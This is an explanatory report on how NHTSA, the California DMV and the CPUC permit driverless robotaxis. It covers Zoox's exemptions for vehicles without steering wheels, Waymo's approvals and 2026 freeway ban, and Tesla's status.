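# Robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals in California: permits, safety reporting and missed launch dates

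## The three approvals behind a paid driverless ride

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers order it with a phone app, and the trip is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. In California the best-known operators are Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon. Tesla, the electric car maker, wants to join them. Companies first test with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over. "Driverless" means that no safety driver is on board, though people may still help remotely. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that when a Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in June 2026, an employee guided it remotely until it could reverse out.

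Waymo adapts Jaguar SUVs designed for human drivers, so each one still has a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox designed its vehicle never to have a driver, so it has no driver's seat or manual controls (the steering wheel, pedals, mirrors and similar equipment meant for a human). Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater unveiled in October 2024, also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

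Leaving out the driver's seat frees room in the cabin. Zoox's vehicle seats four people in two facing rows, behind doors that slide open like an elevator's. It can travel in either direction, so it can leave a dead end or a tight curb without turning around.

The cost saving is harder to judge. A company that omits the steering column and pedals doesn't pay for them, and it doesn't have to buy a finished car and fit sensors to it, but it has to design a vehicle and set up a factory. Maxwell writes that Zoox's existing plant in Hayward, in the East Bay, can reportedly build up to 10,000 vehicles a year. The whole fleet that Zoox recalled in the summer of 2026 was 105 vehicles, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). At that scale the saving on parts hardly matters, and the design would pay off, if at all, only once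 thousands of vehicles are built.

### Vehicle, road and fare

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the vehicle. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates its operation on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid passenger rides and the free rides that companies offer the public before they start charging.

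NHTSA writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the rules on equipment and crash protection that every new vehicle must meet unless the agency exempts it. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights, glass and seat belts, but they don't test how well software drives. NHTSA didn't announce until July 2026 that it would join a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop the first national performance standards for autonomous vehicles, according to Tolomia. For now, a robotaxi can meet every federal equipment rule and still drive badly, so it is largely up to California to check its driving before it carries the public.

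NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale either. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer determines that a vehicle meets all the applicable standards, using any tests and calculations it can defend, and attaches a label certifying this. In the European Union, by contrast, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. Once vehicles are on sale in the United States, NHTSA buys and tests some of them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect. This power covers software as well as hardware. Zoox's recall followed the drive into the smoke, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which its vehicles failed to recognize active freeway construction zones or ramp closures.

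Self-certification is easy for a converted car because the original manufacturer has already done it and the controls remain in place. Waymo has therefore not had to seek an exemption like Zoox's, as Tolomia explains. Some of the standards are written for vehicles in which a person looks through the windshield and presses a pedal, and the manufacturer of a vehicle without controls cannot truthfully certify that the vehicle meets a requirement for a part it lacks. Zoox's federal exemption covers eight standards, including those on windshield defrosting and brakes.

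A demonstration exemption lets a company run vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards, for research or display. The company may carry passengers but can't charge fares. Zoox received this exemption in August 2025. To charge fares, it needed a Part 555 exemption, which temporarily allows commercial use of a limited number of vehicles. NHTSA granted that on July 30, 2026.

NHTSA is also working to change the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). By then Tesla was testing the Cybercab on public roads in Austin, Texas, as Curry reported in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (2026). If NHTSA rewrites a standard in this way, a vehicle without controls no longer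 needs an exemption from it. A manufacturer whose design met all the standards could self-certify like any other carmaker.

Before the DMV issues a deployment permit, which allows a company to operate autonomous vehicles beyond testing, it must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington points out, so the decision depends heavily on the department's judgment. A company must first test with a safety driver and then without one. Under rules announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The permit covers only a specified operational design domain, meaning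 the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system may drive. The company has to go back to the DMV to add a city.

The CPUC's authority comes from much older law. California regulates anyone who carries people by motor vehicle for pay as a "charter-party carrier", a category that includes chartered buses and limousines, and the commission has placed robotaxi companies in it. The carrier permit alone does not allow autonomous rides, with or without someone behind the wheel, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) noted when Tesla applied for one. To offer those rides, a company must enter one of the commission's autonomous vehicle programs. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* divides these into pilot programs, which forbid fares, and deployment programs, which allow them. Each requires the matching DMV permit.

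The commission examines how a company will treat its passengers. An applicant for driverless deployment must explain how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a human during the trip, what the company will do if someone hostile approaches the vehicle, and how all of this will work for passengers who are blind or have limited mobility.

A dispute over San Diego shows how the DMV and the CPUC divide responsibility for robotaxis. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge fares in new parts of Northern and Southern California. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, protested. It argued that stalled Waymo cars could block trolley tracks, that the service would hurt the taxi trade, and that cities should have a say in whether to allow robotaxis. CPUC staff set all three points aside in the *Disposition of Waymo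 Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They wrote that the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road, and that competition and local control are policy questions for a separate rulemaking. Staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the CPUC's requirements, and they found that it did.

The DMV approved Waymo's larger territory on November 21, 2025, but Waymo could not sell driverless rides in the added areas until the commission's approval took effect on August 14, 2026, almost nine months later. A company with DMV approval must still wait for the commission's. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company's authority from the commission lapses automatically.

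Airports are the only local bodies with a real veto, because a carrier needs an airport's permission to serve it. The commission had limited driverless airport trips to companies in its deployment program. In the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft dated September 4, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed also allowing them as free pilot rides. The commission has since voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports, according to Hale's *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (2026).

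Baker's draft also addressed a problem that affects only vehicles without manual controls. The commission requires charter-party carriers to put their vehicles through a 19-point inspection, which covers windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors, front seat adjustment and the speedometer, among other items. Zoox's vehicle has none of these four, so Zoox had to obtain exemptions before it could carry passengers in the pilot program. Baker proposed that carriers should not need exemptions for equipment that neither state nor federal law requires their vehicles to have. The inspection problem is minor compared with the federal standards, but both stem from rules written for vehicles with drivers.

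The table compares what a company needs before it can charge for a driverless ride in California.

| Authority | Converted car with a steering wheel | Vehicle without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA: the vehicle | Self-certification by the manufacturer; no federal approval | Self-certification if the design meets every applicable standard; otherwise a Part 555 exemption |
| DMV: operation on public roads | Permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment | The same permits |
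| CPUC: carriage of passengers for money | Charter-party carrier permit and driverless deployment permit | The same permits; Zoox also needed inspection exemptions for its pilot |

A converted car such as Waymo's needs only the two state approvals to charge fares, because the manufacturer itself declares that the car meets federal safety standards. Zoox had to get federal approval first, and then still needed approval from both California agencies.

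### Four meanings of "launched"

A robotaxi service launches in four stages. The company first carries its own employees, then gives free driverless rides to members of the public, later charges for them, and finally offers paid service across a metropolitan area. Companies and newspapers have used "launched" for every one of these stages, which may be years apart. Whether a forecast that a company will "launch" in a given year comes true can therefore depend on which stage the reader has in mind.

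Zoox began offering rides to employees in Foster City, south of San Francisco, in February 2023. The vehicles travelled at up to 35 miles per hour on a route of about a mile between two of its offices, according to Freethink's *Zoox deploys first-of-their-kind robotaxis in California*. Nearly four years later, Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, described rides open only to Zoox employees, their families and friends. The vehicles had begun driving in Santa Monica, as the headline says, but the public could not book them through the app.

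California Insider's *Zoox Launches Pilot Program of Free Robotaxi Service in San Francisco* used the same verb, "launches", for the next stage. Riders in that program come from a waitlist and pay nothing. In December 2026 Zoox added eight neighborhoods, and its service now covers much of the city from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m., but Maxwell found no date for opening it to everyone. Expanding the service area does not move a company to the next stage. Zoox has reached paid rides only in Las Vegas. It was due to start charging there in August 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Zoox To Start Charging Passengers Next Week* (2026), and Hall described the service as paid by November.

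A paid driverless service can be very small. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since left the robotaxi business, received California's first driverless deployment permit in June 2022. The CPUC allowed it to run 30 cars on selected streets of San Francisco, at no more than 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain or fog.

Three dates could mark Waymo's arrival in Los Angeles. The company opened its service with a pop-up event in Santa Monica on October 11, 2023. State regulators approved paid driverless rides in March 2024, and that November Waymo opened rides to anyone in its Los Angeles service area. The last date comes closest to the metropolitan stage, though the boundary is a matter of judgment because no agency certifies that a service has become metropolitan, and Waymo's approvals cover "portions" of a region. The first fare is easier to date because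 it requires a permit.

Some accounts of which companies may operate robotaxis also confuse free and paid service. In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times listed Zoox among the companies permitted to deploy driverless taxis in California. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Zoox only under the pilot programs, which don't allow fares. As of February 25, 2026, only Cruise and Waymo had ever applied to the CPUC for driverless deployment. When NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, Zoox still needed deployment permits from both state agencies.

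In July 2025, Tesla began what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but human drivers operate the cars with the help of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that is not fully autonomous, CBT News reported. Because every trip has a driver, the service has not reached even the stage of employee rides. In March 2025, the California DMV listed Tesla among the companies with a permit to test with a safety driver, but Tesla has made little use of the permit. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* reported that the company had again logged no autonomous test miles in the state.

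In December 2026, Waymo charges for driverless rides in California in cars with steering wheels. Zoox offers free driverless rides to waitlisted riders in San Francisco in vehicles without steering wheels. At last report, Tesla still had a person driving each of its cars in the Bay Area.

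## The California DMV's testing and deployment permits

The DMV issues three permits for autonomous vehicles, and a robotaxi company must obtain them in order. The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second driverless testing, and the third deployment. Regulations that the department adopted on April 28, 2026 now govern all three. They also opened California to heavy autonomous trucks, a change the Teamsters union is challenging in court.

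The state legislature passed SB 1298, the statute underlying the DMV's permits, in 2012. The DMV's first testing rules took effect in September 2014, according to The IT Law Wiki. A company had to train its test drivers and carry $5 million in insurance, and it paid $150 to register ten vehicles and 20 drivers, Autoblog (2014) reported. Rules for driverless testing and public use followed in 2018. They required companies to certify, among other things, defenses against cyberattacks and, for vehicles that need no driver, a communication link to a remote operator, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The rules still excluded trucks. The DMV published the first draft of its present rules in April 2025 and revised it twice before adopting it.

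### The three permits

Before it drives on public roads, a company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate the places and weather in which it plans to operate them. It can then apply for the first permit. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. Drivers must have held a valid license for three years, with at most one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, the same sum as in 2014, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance.

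The company can apply to test without a safety driver once its vehicles have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode. The miles must be on public roads throughout the operational design domain it is applying for, so a company that wants to test in downtown San Francisco can't log them all on quiet suburban streets. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles, and heavy trucks need 500,000. The company reports its crashes, system failures and hard-braking events from the past year to the DMV, and certifies that the system can drive without a person in the driver's seat. It must also tell local authorities in writing, in advance, which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles, but the DMV doesn't need their consent.

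To get a deployment permit for driverless vehicles, a company must test them for another 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires proof that the company can pay damages, in addition to the proof it gave for testing. The company must certify that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe for public roads. The DMV can't approve a driverless deployment until 30 days after it has given public notice. The permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

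Members of the public may ride during both testing phases, but the company may not charge fares or receive any other compensation for the ride. A hotel that paid a robotaxi company to carry its guests would therefore seem to break the rule too. Zoox's free rides in San Francisco comply with this rule. The deployment rules contain no such ban, which leaves the CPUC to regulate fares.

| Permit | Autonomous miles before applying (light vehicles) | Fares | Term |
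|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | Forbidden | Two years |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | Forbidden | Two years |
| Driverless deployment | A further 50,000 driverless | Allowed by the DMV, but the CPUC must also permit them | No expiry date |

A company needs DMV approval to change where, when or in what conditions its driverless vehicles operate. It also needs approval to add a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or use a different make or model. Each of these changes requires at least 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. A company with a permit for converted cars must therefore get approval before replacing them with vehicles that have no manual controls.

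### The safety case

Every applicant, even for the first permit, must describe its safety case, which is the argument that the company's engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk. The DMV wants evidence on five subjects. Functional safety covers broken parts and computer failures. The safety of the intended function covers situations in which everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. The other three are cybersecurity, the safety of daily operations, and "artificial intelligence safety", by which the DMV means risks unique to machine learning.

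The description has 14 parts, in which the company explains, among other things, how it will use the vehicles, how many it expects to deploy, what hazards are likely, and how it handles failed tests, maintains the fleet and investigates crashes. Four parts apply only to driverless testing and deployment: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers. The part on remote operations must give the average and maximum connection delay between a vehicle and the person assisting it.

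According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company must explain how its evidence supports its safety case but need not submit all of it to the DMV, because the material can be highly technical and very long. The department also recognizes that no single safety standard covers automated driving systems, so each company states which standards and methods it used. That is sensible for a young technology, but it makes companies' safety cases hard to compare. The public sees even less of the evidence, because companies can redact confidential business information from the version that the DMV may release.

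### What the DMV asks of a vehicle without manual controls

The DMV does not require a steering wheel or pedals. Its deployment rules cover vehicles "not equipped with manual controls for completing the dynamic driving task" (the driving itself). The manufacturer must certify that such a vehicle complies with all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) or provide evidence of an exemption approved by NHTSA. The company must show police the exemption if they ask for it.

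The same choice between compliance and exemption applies to every vehicle in a deployment application, with or without a steering wheel. The certification also covers California's equipment rules. The separate clause on vehicles without manual controls therefore adds little beyond confirming that they can qualify.

Even at the driverless testing stage, well before it charges fares, a company must certify that its vehicle meets the federal standards unless the vehicle is exempt under 49 U.S.C. § 30112(b)(10). A company with an exemption must submit it and describe how the vehicle materially deviates from the standards. The deployment rules don't specify a type of exemption, but a paid service would still need one under Part 555.

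Neither set of rules includes a test for the DMV to check a manufacturer's claim that its vehicle meets the federal standards. Tesla can meet this condition without an exemption by certifying that the Cybercab complies. A false certification would be risky, since the DMV can suspend a deployment permit if the application contains incorrect or misleading information.

The first 50,000 miles of testing are difficult for a vehicle like Zoox's because they require a safety driver who can take physical control. The DMV defines a driver's seat as anywhere inside the vehicle where a person can sit or stand and drive, so temporary controls might be enough. The rules also count miles the manufacturer has tested under its permit, and don't explicitly require them all to be in the same model. This appears to let a company build up the miles in converted cars running the same software, though it would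 then have to explain in its safety case how the system works in the new vehicle.

### Police, fire crews and remote staff

If an ordinary car is blocking a fire engine and its driver is gone, a firefighter may be able to get in and steer it out of the way. For vehicles without manual controls, the DMV relies mainly on the company's remote staff, who must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Any one of these is enough, so the company doesn't have to install a hidden joystick for firefighters.

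The California DMV's regulations require access to manual override only for vehicles that have an override system. The system must let police and firefighters stop or move the vehicle, and the company must train them to use it. This is less demanding than the DMV's announcement of the rules, which listed access to manual override systems among the new requirements. Every company in driverless testing or deployment must publish a plan for first responders and review it at least once a year. The plan explains how to tell whether the vehicle is driving itself, how to cut its electrical power, where it is safe to cut the body to free passengers, and how to get it out of a traffic lane.

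First responders must be able to reach the company's remote staff within 30 seconds, either on a dedicated telephone line or through a voice device they can use near the vehicle. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a general call center wouldn't qualify. The company must staff the phone line whenever the vehicle is on a public road.

Emergency officials can also close an area to robotaxis by sending the company an electronic message, a process known as emergency geofencing. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though cars caught in traffic may take longer to get out. A city that wants to use the system must notify the company in advance, and the company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to set it up.

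The DMV recognizes two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives the system information or a new goal but leaves the driving to it. Remote drivers need an individual DMV permit and a driving record as clean as a safety driver's, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's license. Both must be the company's employees, contractors or designees, and must be trained and certified for each kind of task they handle. The DMV sets no minimum number of assistants per vehicle, but the company must explain how it decides how many it needs.

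In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw an autonomous vehicle make an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV's rules attach no fine to these notices, although news reports called them tickets. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is what happens next. After a notice, the DMV can demand an explanation and, if there is a serious problem, restrict the company's permit.

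The regulations took effect on the day the DMV adopted them, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, but the department phased in some parts:

- **April 28, 2026:** the permit requirements, including the mileage minimums and the safety case, and the power to restrict permits.
- **July 1, 2026:** the 30-second response, emergency geofencing and notices of noncompliance.
- **August 26, 2026:** new monthly data reports for test fleets, due to start 120 days after the regulations took effect. Quarterly reports for deployed fleets began with the third quarter.

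All of these dates had passed by December 2026. However, companies certify that they meet the first-responder requirements when they apply for, renew or amend a permit. A company that renewed a testing permit shortly before July 1 may therefore not have to sign the new certification until 2028, unless it wants to change its operations sooner.

### Restricting or suspending a permit

In 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The new regulations also let the DMV impose restrictions short of a full suspension. It can reduce the number of vehicles in an area, shrink the area, rule out certain types of road or weather, cut the hours, or require the company to put a safety driver back in the car. The department's announcement also mentions speed limits, which are not among the regulations' examples, but that list is not exhaustive. The DMV lifts a restriction once the company has shown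 with data that it has fixed the problem.

Before suspending a permit, the DMV normally has to give 15 days' notice for testing and 30 for deployment. It can act at once against an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the vehicles keep running while it investigates. It also has discretion to immediately suspend deployed vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. This could affect a company like Waymo, whose 2026 recall covered nearly 3,900 robotaxis. A company whose deployment permit is immediately suspended has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must provide one within 21 days of the request, but the vehicles stay off the road in the meantime.

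### How long 100,000 miles takes

Covington calculates that the two phases together require 100,000 miles before a light vehicle can enter driverless commercial service. A fleet can drive that quickly. If a company has 50 cars and each covers 60 miles a day in autonomous mode, the fleet drives 3,000 miles a day and reaches 50,000 on the 17th day. Both phases would then take 34 days of driving. If safety drivers did half of the first phase's driving by hand, that phase would take 34 days and the total would rise to 51.

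The paperwork can easily take longer than the driving. After the first phase, the DMV has ten business days to say whether it has received all the documents for a driverless testing permit, and its testing rules set no deadline for the review that follows. For deployment, it has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete and another 30 to send back corrections. If it uses all of that time, the company waits about 12 weeks before it can resubmit. Other agencies' reviews can add to the wait. Waymo's wait for the CPUC alone lasted several times as long as the 34 days of driving.

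The mileage requirement could delay a very small company, since five cars driving at the same rate would take 334 days to complete the two phases. For a company with a larger fleet, the hard part is making the system good enough to drive without a safety driver and convincing the DMV that it is. The department can ask for more information if the test results don't persuade it, however many miles the company has driven.

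### Objections and the Teamsters' suit

DMV director Steve Gordon said the rules would support the industry's growth while improving public safety and making manufacturers more accountable. The strongest argument for the rules is that they improve enforcement. Police now have a formal way to report violations by driverless cars, and the DMV has a set of measures it can use before a company's record is bad enough for a suspension. Sgt. Scott Smithmatungol of the San Bruno police welcomed the change and told Rodriguez he wished it had been in place when testing started.

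Companies mostly objected to the details, and the DMV accepted many of their objections. It rewrote its definitions of remote drivers and assistants to match the industry's. It changed the geofencing rule after commenters complained that the draft exceeded AB 1777, the 2024 state law behind it. It also kept testing permits at two years and dropped a requirement that truck companies list every route. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which has more than 1,200 member companies, wrote in December 2025 that it supported the DMV's goal of a clear, safe and workable path to deployment.

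Commenters said the DMV's safety case requirement went beyond the usual industry definition, such as the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. They also worried about showing confidential material to outside reviewers. According to Covington, the DMV rejected the first complaint and answered the second by promising confidentiality terms in its contracts with reviewers. The requirement's breadth is a weak reason to drop it, given the lack of federal checks on driving software.

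Covington also notes that a court might find that federal law overrides some of the DMV's requirements, a problem that could outlast these disputes. These requirements, such as the voice device for first responders and a light or display showing that the system is driving, concern vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates.

Cities have more information and more control in emergencies than before, but they still have no veto. Local transportation agencies were represented at a hearing in San Francisco in June 2025, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The new DMV rules don't give cities the say over robotaxis that San Diego's transit agency asked for in its protest against Waymo. They do address the agency's concern about blocked trolley tracks by requiring companies to report whether a stranded driverless vehicle stopped on rail tracks.

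The unions object to driverless heavy trucks. Teamsters California (2026) called the DMV's decision "reckless" in the week of the announcement and said it would go to court. It filed a petition in Alameda Superior Court on August 5, 2026. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), the union argues that the DMV failed to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, as the law requires, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. Within days, the DMV issued its first truck testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak, both for testing with a safety driver.

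The Teamsters' complaint is about trucks, but it asked the judge to repeal the whole package of regulations, which includes the robotaxi provisions. If the union won full repeal, the mileage minimums, the safety case and the DMV's new powers over robotaxis could be repealed along with the truck rules. The judge could also strike down only the truck provisions. The case was still pending when Popa reported on it in mid-August.

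## The Public Utilities Commission's permits and how Waymo obtained them

A robotaxi company must first get a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC and renew it every three years. The commission's rulebook for these carriers, General Order 157-E, is designed for ordinary fleets and drivers. A carrier must own or lease its vehicles, register them commercially and list them with the commission. Robotaxi companies have needed exemptions to use cars owned by a parent company and to hire safety drivers through contractors.

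### The four passenger programs

The commission created two pilot programs for autonomous vehicles in 2018, one with a safety driver in the car and one without. It added two deployment programs in 2020, split the same way.

| CPUC program | Safety driver on board | Fares | DMV permit it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a safety driver |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
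| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

The commission calls a service with a safety driver "drivered." The DMV forbids fares during testing, so a company needs the DMV's deployment permit to charge passengers even while a safety driver is still on board.

A company new to the programs must also file what the CPUC calls a 30-day attestation. The commission wanted each fleet to gain experience on California roads after the DMV issued a testing permit and before the fleet carried passengers.

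From then on, the company's CPUC authority follows its DMV permit. When the DMV changes the operational design domain of a driverless pilot, the company has one business day to tell the CPUC. But a company in driverless deployment can't sell rides in a new area until the CPUC has approved a revised passenger safety plan.

### The passenger safety plan and the advice letter

The passenger safety plan is the main document the commission judges. It must also explain how the company will teach passengers to use the service and how it handles their complaints. If the company wants strangers to share a car, the plan must explain how it will prevent and respond to assault and harassment.

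In the plan that the CPUC approved in August 2026, Waymo said riders could honk the car's horn to find it and use an on-screen prompt to get urgent help, and support staff could send a replacement car if a trip was interrupted. Account holders in California must be at least 18, and Waymo had to explain how it detects children riding alone and how it responds.

Companies submit their safety plan with an "advice letter", a procedure the commission modeled on the one it uses for utilities. A first application for driverless deployment requires a Tier 3 letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, which the commissioners vote on. Later changes that materially affect the safety plan require a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve without a commission vote if the request fits within what the commission has already authorized.

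Anyone can protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds. A protester can argue that the company failed to give proper notice, that the request would break the law or a commission order, or that the letter contains material errors or omissions. A protester can also argue that the matter is already before the commission in a formal proceeding or needs a formal hearing. The last ground is that the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, but a protester can't use it to reopen an earlier decision. If the request follows rules the commission has already set, protesters can't object to the policy itself.

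Opponents therefore get one real chance to stop a company, when the commissioners vote on its first application. To stop it after that, they have to find a fault in the paperwork. Zoox and Tesla have not yet had that first vote.

### The August 2023 approval

Waymo filed its Tier 3 letter on December 12, 2022. By then, the DMV had approved an operational design domain covering San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The commissioners approved Waymo's and Cruise's applications on August 10, 2023. Both companies were already carrying passengers. The vote allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour.

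San Francisco asked the commission for a rehearing. In the request, published by the city's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), the city argued that the CPUC had evidence of almost 600 incidents, reported by members of the public and city workers, in which driverless vehicles had interfered with traffic or other street activity. The city complained that the commission had neither investigated these incidents nor limited the service in response, although it knew that San Francisco lacked enforcement tools of its own.

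The number is evidence of disruption, but it is little help in judging how dangerous Waymo was, because it covers driverless vehicles in general and many kinds of obstruction, and isn't adjusted for miles driven. The city's complaint about enforcement was stronger, because police at that time had no formal way to cite a car without a driver.

The commission held that Waymo had submitted a complete safety plan and met the requirements of the 2020 decision that set up the deployment programs. It acknowledged the concerns about safety and data but left them for its rulemaking. In November 2023 it modified its resolution without withdrawing the approval, which has since survived a legal challenge. San Francisco's wider warning proved partly right when the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, only months after the commissioners had approved the two companies together.

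### Three expansions

Waymo has since expanded its territory three times, each time getting the DMV's approval before sending the CPUC a Tier 2 letter. The dates come from the background to the CPUC's August 2026 approval.

| Area added | DMV approval | Waymo's letter to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Months from DMV to CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County (first approval) | By December 12, 2022 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | At least 7.9 |
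| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 1.6 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 2.1 |
| Wider Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 8.7 |

The Los Angeles expansion drew the most determined opposition of the three. Several protesters asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision, but the commissioners upheld it on June 20, 2024.

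The 2026 approval took more than four times as long as the one before it, but the CPUC wasn't responsible for all of the delay. Waymo had filed within eight or nine days of the DMV's decision in 2024 and 2025, but this time it took 68 days. Staff then had the letter for about three months before asking on May 1 for more information about unaccompanied children and rider safety when the service breaks down. Waymo answered two weeks later, and staff approved the plan 91 days after that. The request was also larger than the earlier ones because it covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, as well as new territory.

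In its protest, San Diego's transit agency had cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example of how Waymo's cars could shut down and block streets. Staff rejected the protest as outside the permitted grounds, but in their second question they asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions.

The new territory covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). The approval allowed Waymo to charge fares throughout that area immediately, but the company said it would expand gradually and prepare San Diego first.

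The current size of Waymo's California operation is hard to determine. Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas nationwide, but neither that count nor the number of cars in its 2026 recall includes a separate figure for California. The CPUC's August 2026 approval defines where Waymo may operate, but not how many cars it may use.

### The freeway restriction

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It restricted the company's deployment permit and driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The CPUC had no part in the decision, which the DMV did not announce until November 17.

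Two incidents on consecutive days prompted it. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

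The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV's main reason was that the vehicles kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The same problem had already led to Waymo's recall and caused the company to pause freeway rides in May 2026, before resuming them later in the year.

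Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that the cars hit nothing. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description is hard to defend for the construction zone, where three cars made the same mistake months after a recall meant to correct it, which suggests a weakness in the software they share. The attempt to pass the patrol cars is a different kind of error, and one case is too few to show a pattern.

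Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) described the halt as temporary. Rides on ordinary streets continue. The company is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, because the restriction doesn't apply to its permit for testing with a safety driver.

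Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, but it has given no timetable. *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) still reported the ban on November 25, and the ban's status in December is unconfirmed.

Waymo has kept its CPUC authority throughout because the DMV restricted its permits but did not suspend them. The restriction still makes the August approval less useful, because robotaxis that must stay on surface streets are slow to cross Los Angeles, and slower still to cross the wider region Waymo may now serve.

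### What the 2025 rulemaking would change

The CPUC opened a new rulemaking on August 28, 2025, and closed the older proceeding it replaced the same day. The new rulemaking's scope includes driver-assistance systems, partnerships between robotaxi operators and other carriers, and the use of privately owned autonomous cars to carry passengers (CPUC, 2025).

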